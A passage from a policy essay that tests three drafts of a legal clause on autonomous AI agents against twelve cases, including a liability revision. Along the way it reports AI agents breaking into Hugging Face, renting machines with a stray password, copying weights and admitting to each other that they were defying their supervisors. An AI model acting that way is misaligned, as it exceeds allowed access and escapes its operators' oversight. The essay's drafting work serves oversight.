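> 2. start another agent, or copy a large model's weights to any machine;
> 3. spend money, or use an account or machine that is closed to the public.
>
> (b) Paragraph (a) does not forbid:
>
> 1. a helper that runs an existing model, has no permission that the agent starting it lacks, and stops when the job ends or someone cancels it;
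> 2. a change to notes, instructions or tools that adds no permission and hides nothing from whoever monitors the system;
> 3. a copy of weights on a machine that the operator controls, if a person with authority over the weights and the machine has approved copies there and the operator can stop the copy within five minutes;
> 4. spending or access that a person with the authority to allow it has approved in writing, for a stated purpose, until the job ends or someone cancels it;
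> 5. a change to a large model, if a named person has approved a written case for it and can explain what the change does, what could go wrong and why the evidence is good enough.
>
> (c) An exception in paragraph (b) applies only if a log that the AI system cannot edit shows that the operator met its conditions. No exception allows an AI system to switch off the monitoring, logs or shutdown controls that people use to oversee it.
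>
> (d) "Operator" means anyone who controls an AI system's permissions, including in private use or during testing. "AI system" includes the software that runs it. A "large model" is one that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or any model trained from its weights. "Knowingly" includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts. An operator knows what its managers know.

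The draft is addressed to operators because they can refuse permissions. Lieu's bill applies only to companies that offer their technology to others and meet its revenue threshold, and it exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. Draft three has no such exemption, so it binds hobbyists too.

"Knowingly" protects an operator that had no reason to expect trouble. Stan reports that the bill Khanna plans would also use the word, with criminal penalties for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Draft three takes a broader meaning of the word from arms-export law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specially designed* section lets officials infer awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" as well as from avoidance of facts. The staff who silenced the alarm avoided the facts about the escaped weights, while the company whose agent had rented machines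 after a cancellation last week disregarded facts it had.

Paragraph (a) is deliberately far too broad, like the export definition of "specially designed". BIS lets exporters go straight to the releases in that definition and stop at the first that fits, and an engineer with three helpers could likewise go straight to (b)(1). That release uses permissions and an end to the task, two of the four substitutes for "self-directed". The release for notes and tools depends on what an edit does, regardless of which layer of the agent it changes.

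A political opponent can make the law sound absurd by quoting its broad opening, (a), without (b). According to the World Economic Forum (2025), breaking a good red line should be obviously unacceptable, and starting another agent is not obviously unacceptable.

Paragraph (c) makes the operator show that a release applies. The IDAIS Beijing statement goes further and puts the onus on developers to demonstrate, before anything goes wrong, that their systems will not cross its red lines. A drafter might soften (c) for small faults in the log. Lieu's bill has a similar exception for trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Such an exception would be reasonable for a missing log entry, but not for weights on a stranger's server, because someone else could copy them again within the hour.

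Draft three doesn't mention goals, but Lieu's bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That wording fits the 2026 Hugging Face break-in badly. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI had intended "just solve this task" when its agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents were pursuing OpenAI's goal by a method it had not intended. The bill also lists behaviour contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", which might cover the method, but a court would first have to decide whether an exercise counts as a high-stakes context.

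Draft three also doesn't exempt testing as such. Lieu's definition, by contrast, excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and a network with an open internet connection arguably isn't one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still argue that the phrase covers its incident.

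The numbers in draft three will go out of date. *Article II*, the definitions section of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, sets a 28-nanometre figure for advanced computer chips but leaves the exact meaning of "AI chips" to an annex. The 10^25 operations and the five minutes could also go into an annex, which an agency would review every year. Lieu's bill requires a yearly update of its own thresholds.

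### The verdicts

| Case | Draft one | Draft two | Draft three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary* | | | |
| 12-item plan | Forbidden (error) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Three helpers | Forbidden (error) | Forbidden (error) | Allowed |
| Instruction file | Forbidden (error) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Settings search | Forbidden (error) | Forbidden (error) | Allowed |
| Compiler | Forbidden (error) | Allowed | Allowed |
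| Growing service | Forbidden (error) | Allowed | Allowed |
| *Target* | | | |
| Nightly retraining | Forbidden | Allowed (error) | Forbidden |
| Escaped weights | Forbidden | Allowed (error) | Forbidden |
| Cancelled job | Forbidden | Allowed (error) | Forbidden |
| Successor's tests | Forbidden | Allowed (error) | Forbidden |
| Unread approvals | Allowed (error) | Allowed (error) | Forbidden |
| Break-in | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed (error) |
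| **Overbreadth** | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Gaps** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Draft three allows the plan, the settings search and the compiler without a release, assuming the search uses only machines the company gave it. Planning isn't on the list in (a), and the other two don't change a large model. The helpers, the instruction file and the growing service each fit a release. Among the targets, the research manager approved all 400 changes but can't explain them, so (b)(5) doesn't apply.

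The clause gets only the break-in wrong. Paragraph (a)(3) covers what the agent did and no release fits, but the staff believed the network was sealed, so the operator did not act knowingly. The real cases are similar. Anthropic traced the open connection in three of its incidents to a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. An agent's knowledge doesn't help a prosecutor prove the operator's, either. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked, but an operator learns of such messages only when somebody reads them.

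Draft three scored well partly because of the facts in these cases. Without the silenced alarm and last week's warning, the operator would not have known about the escaped weights or the rented machines, and the draft would have three gaps instead of one. The same drafter also wrote the clause and chose the cases, which helped the score. Engineers who tried the clause on their own logs would surely find errors that these twelve cases don't show.

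### One revision and its cost

The revision adds a duty that does not depend on what the operator knew:

> (e) Before a job starts, an operator must list by name the outside sites and machines that an AI system using a large model may contact, block all others with software that the AI system cannot change, and test the block. An operator that fails to do so is liable to a civil penalty, whether or not it knew of any danger.

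The break-in is now illegal, because a test would have found the open connection. An inspector can also ask for the list and the test record before the exercise begins, when there is still time to prevent the harm.

But the revision forbids one of the ordinary cases, the helper that looked up an error message. The helper opened a web page that nobody had put on a list, so the operator had failed to block it. The revised draft has one case of overbreadth and no gaps, the same number of errors as before.

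Blocking software can't always distinguish a request for a public page from an attack on the site, because both can go to the same address in much the same form. Exempting the reading of public pages would therefore not be a reliable fix.

Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 jobs a month, three in ten need a page that isn't on the list, and somebody takes five minutes to check and add each site. That is 250 hours of work in the first month. The monthly hours should fall as the list grows, but a longer list also protects less. Most companies that write Python would list PyPI, the public software repository where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The company would have to specify whether an agent may only download from a site or may also upload to it.

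The trade-off still seems worthwhile, because a blocked page delays the company a little, while a break-in harms a stranger who had no say in the exercise. But the duty would not prevent every break-in. According to Scientific American, the attack on Hugging Face stood out for combining several vulnerabilities. An agent that can do that might get through a block that had passed its test, even if the operator had obeyed the law by listing, blocking and testing.

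Dropping "knowingly" for break-ins would cover that case too without covering the helper, so the clause would classify all twelve cases correctly. But the penalty would come only after the damage, and an operator that had tested its network carefully would be as liable as one that had never tested it. A legislature that cares more about compensating victims than about prevention might reasonably prefer this version.

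A drafter could also narrow the new duty to security exercises, which would make it less burdensome, let the helper read its web page again and produce a perfect score. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, offers a precedent. When a critic in an online discussion called its ban on AIs improving other AIs "too unpopular to implement (or, alternatively, too weak to be useful)", the reply was that the ban was less burdensome because it covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. But an agent can access systems without permission during any job, as happened when one that was only supposed to fix some tests rented 20 machines with a stray password.
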